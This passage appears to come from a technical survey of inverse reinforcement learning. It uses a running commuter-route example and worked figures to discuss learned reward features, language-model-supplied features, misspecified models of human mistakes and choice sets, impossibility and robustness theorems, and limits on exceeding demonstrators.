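The main test was Objectworld, a grid of 32 by 32 squares with coloured objects scattered over it. The features are distances to the nearest object of each colour. A square has a positive reward if it is within three steps of one colour and two steps of another, a negative reward if it is near only the first, and zero otherwise. The other colours don't affect the reward. The Gaussian process learned rewards that worked as well as the true one, including on new grids, when it had 16 or more example paths of eight steps each. Linear MaxEnt did worse throughout.

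Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these tasks to be hard for linear rewards, and that MaxEnt should do about as well as the Gaussian process when someone already knows good features. The Gaussian process also needs more computation as the reward gets more complicated, because it has to invert a matrix whose size depends on the number of reference points it uses.

Wulfmeier and colleagues use a neural network instead, and the gradient barely changes. If $D_E(s)$ is the average number of demonstrated visits to state $s$ and $D_\theta(s)$ is the number that the current reward predicts, then

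$$\nabla L(\theta) = \sum_s \big(D_E(s) - D_\theta(s)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(s)$$

The same backward and forward passes as before give the first factor. The second comes from backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each weight in a network affects its output. For the second commuter at zero weights, the differences in visits are +0.167 for the main road, +0.067 for the shortcut and −0.233 for the riverside road. With a linear reward, multiplying these by each route's minutes and adding the results gives the same gradient as before, −0.6. With a deep network, backpropagation carries the same three differences through all the layers, so training can change the features as well as their weights. The inner loop still has to solve the planning problem.

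On Objectworld, the network needed more demonstrations than the Gaussian process to reach the same accuracy. It did better than the Gaussian process on Binaryworld, where every square is randomly red or blue and the features are the colours of the nine squares in a three-by-three block. The reward is positive if exactly four are blue and negative if exactly five are. A Gaussian process tends to assign similar rewards to blocks that differ in one square, but here changing one square can raise the number of blue squares from four to five and make the reward negative. Methods that use conjunctions, such as Choi and Kim's 2013 Bayesian method, would need a separate conjunction for each of the 512 possible blocks.

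Wulfmeier and colleagues then withheld the prepared features and gave a deeper network only the object or colour on each square, so it had to learn distances and counts itself. This took more demonstrations, but with enough of them its accuracy approached that of the network with prepared features. The prepared features are ideal in such simple worlds, so learned ones can at best equal them. Learned features could do better on real images, where preprocessing discards information, but these experiments didn't test that.

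Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki propose a compromise for continuous states. Their method generates candidate features that are polynomials of the state variables, such as squares and products, and selects among them, so the reward stays linear in the features. For example, matching the averages of speed and squared speed also matches the variance of speed.

### Rewards that fit only the demonstrated states

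A learner that builds its own features can find one that fits the record for the wrong reason. Suppose it explains the second commuter's choices with minutes and a feature that marks the shortcut. A weight of −1.833 on that feature reproduces the 50%, 40% and 10% exactly, just as a weight on turns does. But when the seven-minute road with three awkward turns opens, the feature doesn't apply to it, and the reward predicts that 85% of trips will take it. Leaving turns out altogether gave a better forecast, at 38%.

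*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that flexible MaxEnt rewards are prone to this kind of error. The gradient depends only on differences between the demonstrator's visits and the learner's, so it provides no information about places neither visited. A reward fitted this way can reproduce the demonstrations but may be uniformly low elsewhere.

The BC-IRL paper illustrates the problem with a point that moves on a plane towards a goal in the centre. Four demonstrations approach from different directions and form an X. The MaxEnt-based methods learned high rewards along the arms of the X and low rewards between them. New policies were then trained on the learned rewards, starting from places between the arms. Their final squared distance from the goal averaged 0.36 for exact MaxEnt, 0.53 for AIRL and 0.04 for BC-IRL, the paper's own method. These averages are weak evidence by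 themselves, because each method had only three runs and the standard errors were 0.62 for MaxEnt and 0.78 for AIRL.

BC-IRL chooses the reward by its effect on training. It updates a policy under the current reward and measures how far the updated policy's actions are from the expert's. It then differentiates through the policy update to find how the reward should change:

$$\min_\psi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{expert}}\Big[\big(\pi_{\theta'(\psi)}(s) - a\big)^2\Big]$$

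Here $\psi$ stands for the reward's parameters and $\theta'(\psi)$ for the policy's parameters after the update. The policy explores during training, so the reward has to be useful in states the expert never visited.

The stronger evidence comes from a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target. The learners saw 100 demonstrations with targets inside a 0.2-metre cube, and the researchers then placed targets in larger cubes. The table compares the success rate of a cloned policy with those of new policies trained on each learned reward.

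| Side of the test cube | BC-IRL reward | AIRL reward | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 100% | 96% | 86% |
| 0.40 m | 100% | 94% | 56% |
| 0.55 m | 76% | 34% | 35% |

AIRL's reward was much more useful than a copied policy for moderately distant targets, but no better for the most distant ones. This fits the usual argument for learning a reward, but suggests that a flexible reward generalizes only so far beyond the demonstrations.

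The MaxEnt rewards may have been less wrong than they looked. When Szot and colleagues trained three times as long on AIRL's reward for the moving point, the final distance fell to 0.08. The reward peaked close to the goal but gave an agent elsewhere little guidance on how to get there. So part of the failure came from the reward being hard to optimise, rather than from which behaviour it scored highly. Three times as many trials may still be impractical on a physical robot.

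Another reply is that the problem lies in the reward's inputs. The reward for the moving point was a neural network that took raw position as input. If distance from the goal had been the only feature, a single negative weight learned with the ordinary MaxEnt objective would have given useful rewards across the whole plane. Szot and colleagues themselves direct their criticism at learning rewards without hand-designed features. More data can also help, as the gain from richer rewards in Google Maps suggests.

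### Noticing that a feature is missing

If flexible rewards need more data than anyone can collect, a learner could keep a short list of features and watch for signs that something is missing. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, do this with the inverse temperature $\beta$, a number for how consistently a person picks better options:

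$$P(\zeta\mid\theta,\beta) = \frac{\exp(\beta R_\theta(\zeta))}{\sum_{\zeta'}\exp(\beta R_\theta(\zeta'))}$$

Most methods fix $\beta$ in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate $\beta$ and the weights $\theta$ together, updating their joint probability distribution after each demonstration. If some set of weights explains what the person did, high values of $\beta$ become likely. If the behaviour looks close to random under every set of weights, the estimate of $\beta$ falls, and the robot treats this as a sign that its features can't express what the person wants.

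A third commuter drives the ten-minute main road every day to avoid awkward turns. The choice is completely consistent, but a learner that counts only minutes can't account for it. A person who wants to save time should take the eight-minute shortcut, and a person who enjoys driving should take the twelve-minute riverside road. Whether the weight on minutes is −1 or +1, the main road has a probability of 33% at $\beta = 0.1$ and only 12% at $\beta = 1$. After five trips, $\beta = 0.1$ is therefore 173 times as likely as $\beta = 1$, assuming both were equally likely at the start.

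The second commuter's missing feature is harder to detect. If each minute reduces the reward by one unit, $\beta$ is 0.805 when turns are included as a feature and 0.233 when they are not, but someone who has seen only the lower value might just think the commuter is careless. The time-only forecast does slightly worse per trip than a forecast with the right shares, so it would take about 35 trips, on average, to build up odds of 20 to 1 against it.

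A missing feature sometimes leaves no sign in the fit. If a driver takes the riverside road every day for the view, a learner without a feature for scenery will conclude that they like long drives, and the fit will be perfect. Bobu and colleagues regard this as the more fundamental limitation of their method, because a robot can explain the input fairly well with the features it has and mistake what is left over for slight noise. Richer reward models make this more likely because they can find wrong explanations for more of the input. The remedy is more varied input, since a single wrong explanation is unlikely to fit all of it. For example, seeing the driver choose a second scenic road that was also the fastest route would contradict the conclusion that they like long drives.

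### Features taught by people

When a feature may be missing, *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the robot ask about the feature itself, instead of asking for more demonstrations and learning a deep reward from them. For example, a robot arm might carry a cup of coffee over a laptop until its owner pushes the arm away. If the estimated $\beta$ for that push is below a threshold, the robot asks for "feature traces". The owner moves the arm to where the feature is strongest, directly above the laptop, and then guides it steadily away. After several traces, the robot fits a neural network $\phi$ for the new feature, adds it to the list, and uses the original push to set its weight.

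The owner doesn't have to give any numerical ratings, because the order of the states along a trace carries the information. The robot assumes that an earlier state $s$ has a higher feature value than a later state $s'$, allowing for some error, with probability

$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}$$

A trace of 39 states, the average in the experiments, contains 741 pairs of states. Ten traces provide about 7,400 pairs, plus 90 comparisons that encourage all traces to have the same starting value and the same ending value.

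The researchers compared this method with deep MaxEnt IRL on a real robot arm with seven joints. In each of three tasks, the learner knew two features, one of them irrelevant, and had to learn a third: distance from a laptop, distance from the table, or a comfortable distance from a person. Deep MaxEnt IRL also received the known features, along with up to ten carefully varied demonstrations, which were longer than the traces. The rewards learned with traces were closer to the true ones at every amount of data and produced better movements. Deep MaxEnt IRL did not improve consistently as the number of demonstrations rose to ten.

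Twelve people then taught the same three features to a simulated arm, with ten traces each. Their features were less accurate than the experts' on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and both sets of features were far more accurate than an untrained network's. Rewards built on the participants' features still beat deep MaxEnt IRL trained on expert demonstrations from the physical robot.

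All the participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. In a home, the owner would have to work out what the robot was missing, which might be something like "comfort" that is hard to trace with a robot arm. The method also still needed engineers to choose the network's inputs. Training on positions and orientations together was difficult because of chance correlations between them, so the researchers gave the network only one or the other for each feature. In the 2022 extension, where the robot had to learn every feature from scratch, the advantage over deep MaxEnt IRL was less clear when novices taught the features.

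### Features supplied by language models

A person can often just say what matters. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, pair each demonstration with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and ask a language model, GPT-4o, which parts of the robot's state are relevant. The state is a list of 19 numbers that give the positions of the robot's hand, a table, a laptop and a person, along with the hand's orientation. The model returns a mask $m$ with a 1 for each relevant number and a 0 for each irrelevant one. The learner then minimises

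$$L_{\text{MaxEnt}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{s}\sum_j (1-m_j)\,\big|r_\theta(s^{(j)}) - r_\theta(s)\big|$$

where $L_{\text{MaxEnt}}$ is the usual negative log-likelihood and $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with random noise added to its $j$-th number. The second term penalises a reward that changes when an irrelevant number does.

In simulation, a learner that received the same instructions but no masks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well. With a real arm and 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences, the masks reduced by 45% the loss from using the learned reward to choose a movement. Perfectly correct masks would have reduced it by 59%.

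The language model's mistakes were mostly to keep irrelevant numbers. From clear instructions it kept every relevant number, but 21% of the numbers it kept were irrelevant. With vague instructions, such as "Stay away", the irrelevant share rose to 47%, and the model missed 9% of the relevant numbers. Hwang and colleagues then had a second model, GPT-5, compare the demonstration with the shortest path to infer what the person meant to avoid. This cut the irrelevant share to 30% but raised the share of relevant numbers missed to 12%. Training with the penalty was more robust to such errors than setting the masked numbers to zero, probably because zeroing left the learner unable to recover information it needed.

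A mask can only select from what the robot already measures. If the owner cares whether the mug is full, but none of the 19 numbers represents this, no instruction will make the reward depend on it.

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the whole reward as a Python program. The model receives some of the expert's states and some from random behaviour, and writes several programs meant to score the expert's states higher. A search procedure keeps the best programs and prompts the model to revise them, given the states they scored badly. The score comes from AIRL's classifier, so the method is distantly related to MaxEnt IRL, but it uses program search instead of gradient steps.

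On BabyAI, a set of tasks in small grid worlds, the search used eight expert trajectories per task and found programs that perfectly separated expert states from other states, including in trajectories it had not used. Agents trained on a single program for many tasks succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for the true reward and 31% for GAIL, which had 2,000 expert trajectories per task. But the programs read the grid as a table of objects and colours, while GAIL's classifier worked from images, so some of the gap with GAIL reflects the inputs rather than how each method represents a reward.

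The approach is weaker when a state is a long list of measurements. On a simulated humanoid, agents trained on the programs scored about 5,800 to 5,900, while GAIL with 200 trajectories scored 6,521. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder-30B, reasoned poorly about so many numbers in text. Newer models may do better. The search also took about 2,000 model calls for each simulated robot.

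A program that separates states perfectly can still be a poor reward. Sapora and colleagues invented a task that the language model could not have seen before, in which the agent had to open a matching door. Agents trained on the program succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true reward. A program can correctly identify success without helping an agent reach it, and AIRL's reward had the same problem with the moving point. In another task, agents had to open two doors and got stuck until the researchers asked the language model to revise its program so that the reward rose steadily along the expert's path.

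## Whether mistakes can be treated as random noise

Even with a complete list of features, some of what people do is poor evidence of what they want, because they miss turnings, forget about roadworks and set off without checking the traffic. MaxEnt IRL treats these mistakes as random and assumes that their probability falls exponentially with the reward they lose. Critics argue that many human mistakes follow a pattern, and that a learner modelling them as random noise will interpret the pattern as a preference.

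### Why random mistakes do little harm

The case for treating mistakes as random noise starts with the inverse temperature $\beta$, which measures how consistently a person picks better options. The exponential model multiplies the weights by $\beta$, so behaviour depends only on their product, and no record of routes can separate the two. A commuter who cares a great deal about time but chooses carelessly leaves the same record as one who cares half as much and chooses twice as consistently. The earlier fit to the second commuter set $\beta$ to 1, but other values, with the weights rescaled, fit the 50%, 40% and 10% equally well.

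| Assumed $\beta$ | Weight per minute | Weight per turn | Minutes that one turn is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.609 | −3.665 | 2.28 |
| 1 | −0.805 | −1.833 | 2.28 |
| 2 | −0.402 | −0.916 | 2.28 |

A wrong guess about $\beta$ rescales both weights by the same factor, so it doesn't change the estimate of how many minutes a turn is worth to the commuter. This is because the chance of a mistake in the model depends only on how much reward is lost. The commuter is as likely to lose the equivalent of two minutes to turns as to traffic, so the mistakes don't favour one feature over the other. Estimating $\beta$ itself requires fixing the size of the weights first, for example by setting the weight per minute to −1.

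Limited attention can also produce exponential choice probabilities. Rawat and Rust cite a 2015 result by the economists Matějka and McKay, who showed that when gathering information takes effort, people who gather the best amount before choosing choose according to the exponential formula. The result covers single choices, and extending it to sequences would require a model of how people's beliefs change as they learn.

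The learner can correctly estimate how many minutes of travel are as bad as one turn at any $\beta$, as long as all the demonstrations share the same $\beta$. Suppose two drivers both consider a turn as bad as 2.28 minutes of travel and lose one unit of reward per minute, but one has a $\beta$ of 0.2 and the other a $\beta$ of 3. If the learner pools equal numbers of their trips and fits a single set of weights, its estimate is about 2.7 minutes. Methods designed for demonstrators of mixed quality can reduce this modest error.

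### A shortcut that some drivers have never heard of

Suppose the 50%, 40% and 10% come from 100 commuters making one trip each. Of the 50 on the main road, 25 have never heard of the shortcut and would have taken it if they had.

| | Main road | Shortcut | Riverside road | Weight per minute | Weight per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded trips | 50% | 40% | 10% | −0.805 | −1.833 |
| Trips if everyone knew all three roads | 25% | 65% | 10% | −0.458 | +0.04 |

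The informed drivers are practically indifferent to awkward turns. The learned weights make a turn as bad as 2.28 minutes of driving because the model treats the effects of ignorance as dislike. Changing $\beta$ doesn't fix this, since it rescales both weights together. More trips don't help either if the new drivers are equally ignorant. The model fits the recorded trips perfectly despite the error.

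This can happen even if every driver follows the exponential model exactly among the roads they know. Suppose half of all commuters don't know about the shortcut, and everyone has weights of −0.805 per minute and −0.041 per turn. The informed half choose the shortcut 80% of the time. The other half split five to one between the main road and the riverside road. Together they produce exactly 50% on the main road, 40% on the shortcut and 10% on the riverside road, even though they dislike a turn only as much as three extra seconds of driving.

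A signpost at the turn-off would expose the error. In the version shown in the table, it would raise the shortcut's share from 40% to 65% without changing the minutes or turns, and the fitted reward cannot explain that rise. Without a signpost, the error would stay hidden until someone used the reward. If the city opened the seven-minute road with three awkward turns and told everyone about it, the informed drivers' reward would predict a 53% share for that road, while the fitted reward would predict 2%.

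### Mistakes that look like preferences

*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) collects everyday cases of this kind. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew the opening hours would infer that they wanted a walk. Someone might take a drug that doesn't work because they believe it works, because they picked up the wrong pill or because they want its side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, the learner may conclude that they enjoy resetting them.

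Steinhardt and Evans also analyzed an example of procrastination, in which Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. A rational person who cared about the paper would write it on the first day, because finishing early is slightly better, and one who didn't care would never write it.

Psychologists often explain such delays by hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of anything $d$ days away by $1 + kd$. Suppose $k$ is 1, a day's work has a value of $-1$, and finishing has a value of 2.4, received the day after the work. Working today is worth $-1 + 2.4/2 = 0.2$ to Alice. Working tomorrow is worth $-1/2 + 2.4/3 = 0.3$, so she puts it off. She makes the same comparison the next morning and puts it off again. Although she values finishing the paper throughout, she does the work only on the last day, when the only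 alternative is never finishing, which is worth 0.

Steinhardt and Evans ran two learners on Alice's record. The first modeled her as rational apart from an unknown amount of random noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to her caring less about finishing than about avoiding the work. When she finished on the ninth day, it fitted the whole sequence with a high level of noise, and its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly where it had started. The second learner allowed for hyperbolic discounting, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

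The noise estimate did signal a problem here, as it can when a feature is missing, but only on the last day. A learner given a week of Alice's behavior would have reported a false conclusion with high confidence.

A model that predicts actions better can still infer the wrong reward. If someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100, a model in which they enjoy boring work predicts 99% of their actions correctly. A model with the right goal but a slightly wrong idea of how the work leads to it could easily do worse. Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that richer data would favour the right goal, since people who study for an exam study differently from people who like studying. They call the objection reasonable, but note that language models that ignored grammar had predicted text better than models built on it.

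### What the person could have chosen

The ignorant commuters illustrate a more general error, in which the learner is wrong about the options a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes they also considered the cheaper, larger packet next to it will infer that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

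They simulated such errors in four grid worlds where a person guides a robot towards a goal past patches of lava. In each trial, the simulated person gave the best demonstration among the options they had, and the robot interpreted it using a different set of options. The table shows the average reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. A negative loss means the error happened to help.

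| Did the person have the best option? | The robot's assumed set of options | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing and some added | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing and some added | 2.06 |

The typical error was harmless, with a median loss of zero in every row. The large average in the last row comes from a few very large losses, the worst almost 25. Freedman and colleagues also prove that the average loss is exactly zero if the person would give the same demonstration from either set of options and the two sets are equally likely to be swapped.

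A learner can infer the opposite of what a person wants when the person's choice is the worst of the options the learner assumes they had. Suppose a driver knows only the 12-minute riverside road and a 15-minute lane, and takes the riverside road to save time. The learner wrongly assumes the driver was choosing between the riverside road and the 10-minute main road. Neither of those roads has awkward turns, so the learner will infer that the driver took the slower one because they like long drives, when they were trying to save time.

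Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should assume too many options rather than too few. For the commuters who don't know the shortcut, this advice reduces the learner's error but doesn't eliminate it. The commuters still choose the main road over the riverside road far more often than not, so the learner gets the right sign for time, but including the shortcut among their options makes it infer a large penalty for turns. The experiments chose the sets of options at random, which Freedman and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. In one further test, the simulated person had a more natural bias and considered only paths that ended at the goal, and overlooking a single path led to a loss of 0.67.

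### Separating the planner from the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to infer both a person's reward and the mistakes they make.

Suppose a person is described by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner is a rule that turns any reward into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the resulting policy $\pi = p(R)$. Any reward could have produced this policy, because the planner could be one that ignores its reward and always returns $\pi$. So without an assumption about the planner, behaviour does not rule out any reward.

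Ng and Russell found a different ambiguity, and watching an optimal agent in enough different environments can remove much of it. When the planner is also unknown, more environments may not help, because a strange enough planner can account for the behaviour in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a machine with no knowledge of the planner cannot avoid the risk of a large loss by acting cautiously. An earlier theorem implies that, for any policy the machine follows, there is a reward under which its loss is at least half the worst possible.

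Results like this often lose their force once the learner prefers simple explanations, but this one doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any pair that produces the policy must contain roughly as much information as the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come close to that minimum:

- a planner that always returns the observed policy, with a reward of zero
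- a planner that takes whatever pays most at this moment, with a reward of 1 for each action the person actually takes and 0 for the others
- a planner that takes whatever pays least at this moment, with the negative of that reward

A preference for simplicity favours the absurd pairs, because a realistic account of someone's biases and desires has to specify more than the policy. It also cannot distinguish a realistic account from its mirror image, in which both the planner and the reward change sign. In the exponential model, the mirror image has weights of +0.805 per minute and +1.833 per turn, and a $\beta$ of −1. The second commuter then loves long drives and awkward turns but is exponentially more likely to choose routes they dislike. This version predicts 50%, 40% and 10%, and its predictions match the ordinary model's on every future map.

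The theorem's claim about simplicity is open to some dispute, because program lengths depend on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the realistic pair has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, but how to define "reasonable" is an open problem.

A MaxEnt learner avoids the result by fixing the planner before it sees any data. The demonstrations cannot confirm this assumption about people, but some such assumption is unavoidable, and "people usually choose what they like better" is more credible than the opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann also accept that assumptions are needed. They infer from people's frequent agreement about when someone else is being irrational that people share such assumptions, and they propose building these into the learner. The theorem means that neither a good fit nor a simple explanation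 can show that the assumed planner is right, but it does not count against the exponential model in particular.

### What the model identifies and what it tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in a learner's causal-entropy model leave the inferred reward intact.

Even a correct model only partly identifies the reward. With two actions in each of ten states, a policy has ten free probabilities, while a reward function has at least twenty values. Two kinds of change to the reward never affect a causal-entropy policy. The first is potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to each step for some function $\Phi$ of the state, so that gains at one step are offset at another. Moving the −3 between the turn-off and the roads after it was a change of this kind. The second redistributes reward among the possible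 outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward, such as replacing a fair bet on ±2 with a fair bet on ±5.

Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by these two changes and multiplication by a positive number. The remaining ambiguity is therefore harmless in the original environment, but not in one with different transition probabilities. There, no standard model of the person guarantees the right optimal policies, even if it describes the person perfectly. But Rawat and Rust report that observing the same person in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities identifies the reward up to a constant, provided that the model of their behaviour is correct.

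Skalse and Abate use "robust" in a strict sense. Suppose the person's behaviour comes from one model and the learner assumes another. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward that reproduces the behaviour perfectly under its assumed model. That model is robust to the mismatch if every reward the learner could find this way ranks all policies in the true order. An inferred penalty of 2.28 minutes fails this test whether the true penalty is 2.05 minutes or zero.

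By this standard, the causal-entropy model tolerates any error in the entropy weight $\alpha$, which multiplies the entropy bonus, but no other error. Maximising $R + \alpha H$ gives the same policy as maximising $R/\alpha + H$, so a learner that assumes $\alpha = 1$ recovers $R/\alpha$, which ranks everything as $R$ does. Since $\alpha = 1/\beta$, this extends the result in the commuter's table to every decision process.

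Under a less demanding standard, the inferred reward only needs to have the same optimal policies as the true one. The action model, in which people compare turns by the best route that follows each one, does much better on this standard. It tolerates any pattern of mistakes as long as every action has a nonzero probability and the best action in each state is the most likely. MaxEnt can fail under these conditions because it compares whole routes. Suppose 55% of drivers turn off the main road and then split equally between two side roads. The action model infers that turning off is better, but MaxEnt infers that the main road is best, because 45% of drivers take it and only 27.5% take each side road. If these drivers usually get each turn right, then turning off is in fact better and MaxEnt is wrong, whatever pattern their mistakes follow.

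None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Suppose a person can do a job now for a benefit of 100 at the next step. They discount by 0.95 and the job costs them 94.5, so it is worth $95 - 94.5 = 0.5$ to them, and with $\beta = 1$ they accept 62% of the time. A learner that knows the benefit but assumes a discount of 0.96 will infer a cost of 95.5 from this acceptance rate. Anyone who later combines that cost with the correct discount will value the job at −0.5 and advise the person to refuse it.

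*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that, in the worst case, a nearly correct discount can give a badly wrong ranking, contrary to what Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2023. The paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies alike. However small the error in the discount or the transition probabilities, the models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which the rewards are almost unrelated. Small errors can matter this much because the theorem puts no limit on how large the cancelling amounts can be. In the job example, if the benefit is 1,000 instead of 100, a discount error of 0.001 is enough to reverse the advice.

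The damage also depends on how people use the reward. A planner that keeps the wrong discount of 0.96 along with the inferred cost of 95.5 values the job at 0.5 and gives the right advice. The advice can be wrong when someone treats the cost as a fact about the person and combines it with a different discount.

Small errors in the observed policy can do as much harm on this scale. A commuter who slightly dislikes driving, at −0.01 per minute, takes the shortcut, main road and riverside road on 34.0%, 33.3% and 32.7% of trips if turns don't matter. One who slightly likes driving has the same shares in reverse, so opposite preferences produce almost identical records. When behaviour is this close to random, the otherwise harmless ambiguity in $\beta$ matters. If $\beta$ is 1, confusing the two commuters hardly matters, because neither can lose more than 0.04 units of reward a trip. But the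 same record also fits someone with a $\beta$ of 0.01 who loses a full unit for every minute of driving, and they could lose 4 units a trip from the same mistake.

These are worst-case theorems, so a single bad pair of rewards makes a model fail. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the set of rewards might rule out the bad cases, though the set must still contain the true reward. Using a short list of features limits the set. If only 10% of the commuters had not heard of the shortcut, and everyone otherwise followed the exponential model, the true penalty for a turn would be 2.05 minutes and the learner would still estimate 2.28. The error in this example is small when few drivers are unaware of the shortcut, and half of them must be unaware before the learner mistakes indifference to turns for a strong dislike. The other two problems hardly arise in road networks, because the transitions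 are known and route models rarely discount. The theorems are more worrying for flexible rewards in settings where nobody knows how people weigh the future.

### Modelling the mistakes

One response is to build known biases into the planner. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Evans and colleagues infer preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, as the second learner did for Alice. Singh and colleagues (2018) allow for different attitudes to risk, which could account for the cautious gambler whom MaxEnt could not fit without a feature for risk.

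Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, add that a bias can make preferences easier to infer. In one of their examples, reaching for either of two rewards, worth 1 and 4, risks a fall into a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell which one is. An optimist underestimates the danger and goes for the larger reward, which reveals the preference.

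The second commuter's mistakes are informative in the same way. If they had taken the main road every morning, an observer could conclude only that they dislike extra driving and that they find a turn worse than two minutes of it. Their occasional trips on the other roads narrow the estimate to 2.28 minutes per turn. This benefit depends on the right model of the mistakes. Chan and colleagues tried many models from behavioural psychology and found that assuming the wrong one could cause large errors in the inferred reward. The errors shrank as the assumed model came closer to the real one, which is more encouraging than the worst-case theorems.

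There are many biases, and someone has to decide which to include. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) instead tried to learn the planner from data, in a separate step from learning the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say this method has significant practical challenges.

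The impossibility theorem implies that a learned planner still needs an assumption that the recorded behavior can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann mention two that researchers have used. The learner can assume that people are close to noisily rational and look for small departures from noisy rationality, or it can study the planner on tasks where the reward is already known. The second is easier to check, but it assumes that people make the same kinds of mistake on both sets of tasks. A driver's errors in a timed race, where the goal is known, may be poor evidence of whether they have heard of a shortcut to work.

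### Tests on people

Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2015 study by Hula and colleagues in which noisy rationality explained people's behaviour on several data sets better than the alternatives. Skalse and Abate cite Orsini and colleagues (2021), who found detectable differences between human demonstrations and data generated by the standard models. These findings are compatible, since the best available model can still be measurably wrong. Near-duplicate routes are one known weakness, as the path-choice experiment by Bobu and colleagues showed.

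Predicting how people respond to a change is a harder test of a model than fitting existing behaviour. Rawat and Rust point to field experiments in which economists estimated a model of sequential choice from a control group and accurately predicted how the treatment group would respond. One dates from 2006 and another, on how readers pay for serialised fiction, from 2026. These successes are evidence that such models can forecast behaviour. They are weaker evidence that the models identify people's preferences correctly, because a model can predict the response to one change while being wrong about why people behave as they do.

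Rawat and Rust discuss two studies from 2025 that separate beliefs from preferences. Anderson and colleagues examined where professional tennis players aim their serves. They treated the reward as known, 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and inferred the servers' beliefs about their chances from the record of their serves. They argue that the players' departures from the best strategy come from distorted beliefs about how each serve affects the chance of winning. Mu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about laboratory subjects, whose beliefs differed from those that Bayes' rule implies.

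These errors are in the servers' beliefs about what an action leads to, which are the transition probabilities they act on, and the causal-entropy model does not allow for errors of this kind. Changing $\beta$ cannot correct for them. A learner that assumed the servers knew their true chances, and was not told that they wanted to win, would have had to explain where they aimed as a preference for one side of the court. Anderson and colleagues could avoid that conclusion only because the rules of tennis supply the reward, which inverse reinforcement learning normally has to infer.

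## Learning to do better than the demonstrators

If people make mistakes, a learner that understood their aims could in principle pursue them better than they do. The policy that MaxEnt learns can't, because it matches the demonstrators' average features and therefore earns their average reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, state this as a formal ceiling. If $N$ demonstrators supply equal numbers of trips, the learned policy $\pi$ earns

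$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}[r]$$

The property that guarantees the learner will do no worse than the demonstrators also guarantees that it will do no better.

The ceiling applies only to the stochastic policy. A planner can instead use the fitted reward to choose the best route every time. Doing so raises the average reward from −8.30 to −8.05 if the second commuter's trips off the main road are random mistakes.

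But the planner can do worse than the demonstrators when they share an error. When half the drivers had never heard of the shortcut and their true weight per turn was only −0.041, MaxEnt fitted the same reward as for the second commuter, so the planner still picked the main road. Under the true reward, the shortcut scores −6.48, the recorded trips average −7.58, and the main road scores −8.05. Always taking the main road is therefore worse than the drivers' average by the equivalent of 35 seconds a trip.

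In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove similar results for models that copy actions. A model that reproduces the average behaviour of several experts can't beat the best of them. If it always picks its most likely action, it effectively takes a majority vote, which removes uniformly random errors and can combine experts who are good at different things. With driving data, though, such a vote would never choose a road that none of the drivers knew. Their two chess models, one trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and the other on games by players rated up to 1300, both played at about 1500 when they nearly always chose their most likely move. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed its data, which they link to a lack of diversity in the games.

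### Ranked demonstrations

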